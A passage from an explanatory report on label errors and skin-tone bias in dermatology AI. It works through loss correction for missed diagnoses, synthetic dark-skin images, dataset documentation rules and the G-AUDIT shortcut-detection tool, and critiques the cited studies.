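Suppose that labels miss 40% of eczema on dark skin and add no false cases. Of 100 true cases, 60 have the label, and each contributes $(\ell_1 - 0.4\,\ell_0)/0.6$ to the total loss. The other 40 each contribute $\ell_0$, which wrongly rewards the model for answering "no eczema". The total is

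$$60 \times \frac{\ell_1 - 0.4\,\ell_0}{0.6} + 40\,\ell_0 = 100\,\ell_1,$$

the same as if every label had been right. The labelled cases cancel out the harm that the unlabelled ones do, even though nobody knows which ones those are.

Wang and colleagues use a separate $m$ and $w$ for each group. They also tried group peer loss, a related method that compares each example's loss with the loss on a randomly mismatched image and label. When the two classes are equally common, this method requires only one number per group, $1-m-w$.

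Wang and colleagues tested both methods on datasets about income, reoffending, credit and law students, after adding errors to the labels. In the income data, training on the faulty labels produced a gap of 8.4 percentage points between men and women on equalized odds. The corrected loss reduced the gap to about 1.5 points, and accuracy rose from 76% to 81% when the developers knew the exact error rates. When they used estimated rates, the gap was just as small, but accuracy stayed at 76%. In the credit data, the corrected loss increased the gap from 2.7 points to about 12. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size of 1,000 people, and collections of dark-skin images for a single disease are usually even smaller.

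### Wrong error rates and faint signs

The correction is only as good as the error rates. Suppose the labels miss 40% of cases, but the developer assumes that they miss a share $\hat{m}$. With no false cases, a well-trained model's output for an image with true probability $p$ of eczema is

$$f = p \times \frac{1-0.4}{1-\hat{m}}.$$

| Share of missed cases the developer assumes | Model's output | True probability needed before the model answers "eczema" |
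|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | $0.6p$ | 0.83 |
| 20% | $0.75p$ | 0.67 |
| 40% (correct) | $p$ | 0.50 |
| 60% | $1.5p$, up to 1 | 0.33 |

An audit with 206 true cases would measure a sensitivity of 59% to within about seven percentage points. A developer who relied on that estimate could end up with a threshold anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56, a large improvement on 0.85 without correction.

Correcting labels that are already right can make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues applied the loss to the income data without adding label errors, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and the gap between men and women grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

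Their method of estimating the rates, confident learning, is also a poor fit for dermatology. It worked when they flipped labels at random, but on SkinCon it was poor at finding redness that annotators had probably missed, so its estimate of $m$ could be too low. The rates should therefore come from an audit.

Correcting for the average miss rate fails when errors depend on the image, even if that rate is known exactly. In the earlier example, annotators miss 10% of eczema with clear redness and 90% with faint redness, which averages 40% overall. Correcting for 40% gives the model an output of $1.5p$ where redness is clear, where $p$ is the true probability of eczema. The output reaches the diagnosis threshold of one half when $p$ is only 0.33, which causes false alarms. Where redness is faint, the output is about $0.17p$, which can never reach one half, so the model misses these cases.

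A developer could estimate separate rates for clear and faint redness, but someone would have to grade the redness, and the audit would need enough true cases in each grade. Relabelling the images with faint redness using a better reference may take little more work and would correct the labels themselves.

### Synthetic images of dark skin

Another approach is to create images of dark skin for which the diagnosis is already known. If a pathologist has confirmed a melanoma on light skin, a developer can darken the skin in the photograph and keep the label. One advantage over asking annotators to label real photographs of dark skin is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on what they can see in the image.

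But keeping the label is only safe if the disease would have looked like that on dark skin, or, in the notation used earlier, if $P(X_Z \mid Z, a)$ is the same for both groups. For inflammation it is not. Suppose that the dermis sends back 100 units of light under healthy skin and 80 under a rash. With the shares of red light calculated earlier (87% remaining in fair skin and 19% in dark skin), and ignoring glare, the picture changes as follows:

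| | Healthy skin | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| Real fair skin | 87 | 70 |
| Real dark skin | 19 | 15 |
| Fair skin with only the background darkened | 19 | 70 |

In the last row, the rash is more than three times as bright as the surrounding skin, when it should be slightly darker. Darkening the whole picture would avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't turn eczema in the elbow crease into bumps on the outer arm.

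*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) darkens only the background of an image, to stop a melanoma classifier from using skin tone as a clue to the diagnosis. The software finds the part of a magnified image that the classifier relies on, treats it as the lesion and repaints the surrounding skin in a different tone. Attia and Mukherjee report that errors caused by the background fell nearly fourfold without loss of accuracy.

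This is reasonable for moles and melanomas, where surrounding skin should matter less, but Attia and Mukherjee also suggest that the method transfers to conditions whose appearance changes with pigmentation. For those conditions, leaving the lesion unchanged is most likely to be wrong. This training would teach a model to ignore skin tone when it judges the colour of a rash, even though it should take skin tone into account.

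The test on real dark skin used 100 images, half of them melanomas. A measured sensitivity of 80% on 50 melanomas would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Attia and Mukherjee also separate out images that differ too much from the mostly light-skinned training data, so that unfamiliar images do not count against the model. But an unfamiliar appearance is a likely cause of misdiagnosis in patients with dark skin, so results without those images would be too favourable. Attia and Mukherjee found that the particular skin tones mattered little and breaking the link between background and diagnosis produced the gain.

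Other developers generate entirely new images. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) adapted an image generator using 1,407 magnified images of skin they classed as dark, then added 808 synthetic images to a collection of 17,728. Accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, but the area under the curve fell from 0.977 to 0.948.

The baseline was tested only on real images, while the new model's test set included synthetic ones. If about 15% of the synthetic images went into that set, as the study's split implies, they made up only about 4% of it, too few to explain a gain of seven points. The gain more likely came from a better-placed cut-off, because the area under the curve, which does not depend on the cut-off, got worse. The study does not report accuracy by skin tone, so it does not show that bias fell. Its classifier also separated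 growths of pigment cells from other growths, so melanomas and harmless moles were in the same class.

The skin-tone labels are doubtful too. Shabu and colleagues calculated them from the colour of each image, which placed 1,352 images in type VI and only 55 in type V. This jump suggests many images were dark because of shadows or because the lesion filled the frame. An image generator trained on them might have learned to make dim pictures of light skin. Shabu and colleagues did find a small improvement in outlining lesions on real images, with overlap rising from 0.82 to 0.85, but they again did not break down the results by skin tone. No dermatologist checked the synthetic images.

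The best evidence on rashes comes from photographs of children at a hospital in Bologna, and it is also weak. In *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues started with 8,000 photographs of 273 children with nine conditions. Only three of the conditions had examples on darker skin, from at most four or five children per condition. They adapted an image generator to sets of 14 to 29 pictures and tried adding different numbers of synthetic images to the training data.

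With the smallest addition of synthetic images, a ratio comparing error rates between darker and lighter skin (1 means equal) improved from 0.65 to 0.76 on average. Average accuracy was already about 91% in both groups. The ratio also rose from 0.65 to 0.92 for head lice, for which the researchers had made no synthetic images, and fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for one type of rash. Changes like these could easily be random variation between training runs.

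Bellatreccia and colleagues cut the photographs into small pieces and divided them at random, so pieces from the same child could appear in both training and test data. They acknowledge that this makes the results unreliable. A model could score well by recognising the child's skin instead of the disease. This would affect results for children with dark skin most, because there were so few of them. Computer scientists reviewed the synthetic images, and the team plans to have dermatologists review them.

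A convincing test would use real patients with dark skin who are not in the training data, diagnoses from a better source than photographs, and enough cases to report sensitivity by skin tone. It would also include a model trained on the same number of extra synthetic images of light skin, to check that any gain came from the skin tone rather than just from more varied training.

### What developers have to document

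Users of a dataset can judge these risks only if its documentation gives the sources of the labels separately for each skin tone. For example, if biopsies supplied the labels for 70% of 800 light-skin images but only 20% of 200 dark-skin images, the dataset's creators could truthfully report that 60% of all labels came from biopsies.

Existing proposals and rules cover parts of this. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators publish a datasheet describing how they labelled the data and which subpopulations it contains. In January 2025 draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of AI medical devices to explain how they established the reference standard, including the qualifications of any clinicians whose judgement it relies on, and to report performance by subgroup. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they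 annotate and label data and to check for possible biases.

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for the labels at each skin tone. A company could truthfully report that three qualified dermatologists labelled its test images and that its model had equal sensitivity on light and dark skin, even if the model had copied the dermatologists' errors. A more informative report would give, for each skin tone, the share of labels from each source, the annotators' agreement and the results of an audit. For visible signs, Li and colleagues recommend publishing the odds ratio between dark and light skin within the same disease.

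### The Johns Hopkins and FDA audit tool

Software can do some of this checking automatically. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of a tool called G-AUDIT to skin lesions. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which Whitehead reported on in July 2026 in *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI*.

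G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, meaning features that a model could use to guess the label without recognising the disease. It gives each recorded attribute $A$, such as age, skin colour or the year of the photograph, two scores. *Utility* is the information that the attribute gives about the label $Y$,

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. *Detectability* measures how well a neural network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both are high.

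Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions, leaving out any with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size probably reveal the camera or clinic, and a model could learn that one clinic's pictures more often show malignant lesions. In a simulated worst case, relying on a shortcut this strong lowered the area under the curve by about 0.2.

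However, the utility of zero for skin colour could easily give false reassurance about the labels. It means that, among images with a recorded skin type, knowing the skin type did not help to predict the recorded label. G-AUDIT does not check whether that label is correct. Suppose 1,000 lesions on light skin include 100 cancers and 1,000 on dark skin include 200. If every cancer on light skin is labelled malignant, but only half of those on dark skin are, each group has 100 lesions labelled malignant. Skin colour then has a utility of zero, although 100 cancers on dark skin are mislabelled. The score can also be above zero when every label is correct, if the disease is more common in one group.

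A developer could still use the method to study label bias by auditing the labels against a reference standard and then defining $Y$ as whether each label was wrong, instead of as the label itself. The utility of skin colour would then measure how much skin tone helps to predict labelling errors. The same calculation for the year, camera, clinic and annotator could suggest where the errors came from.
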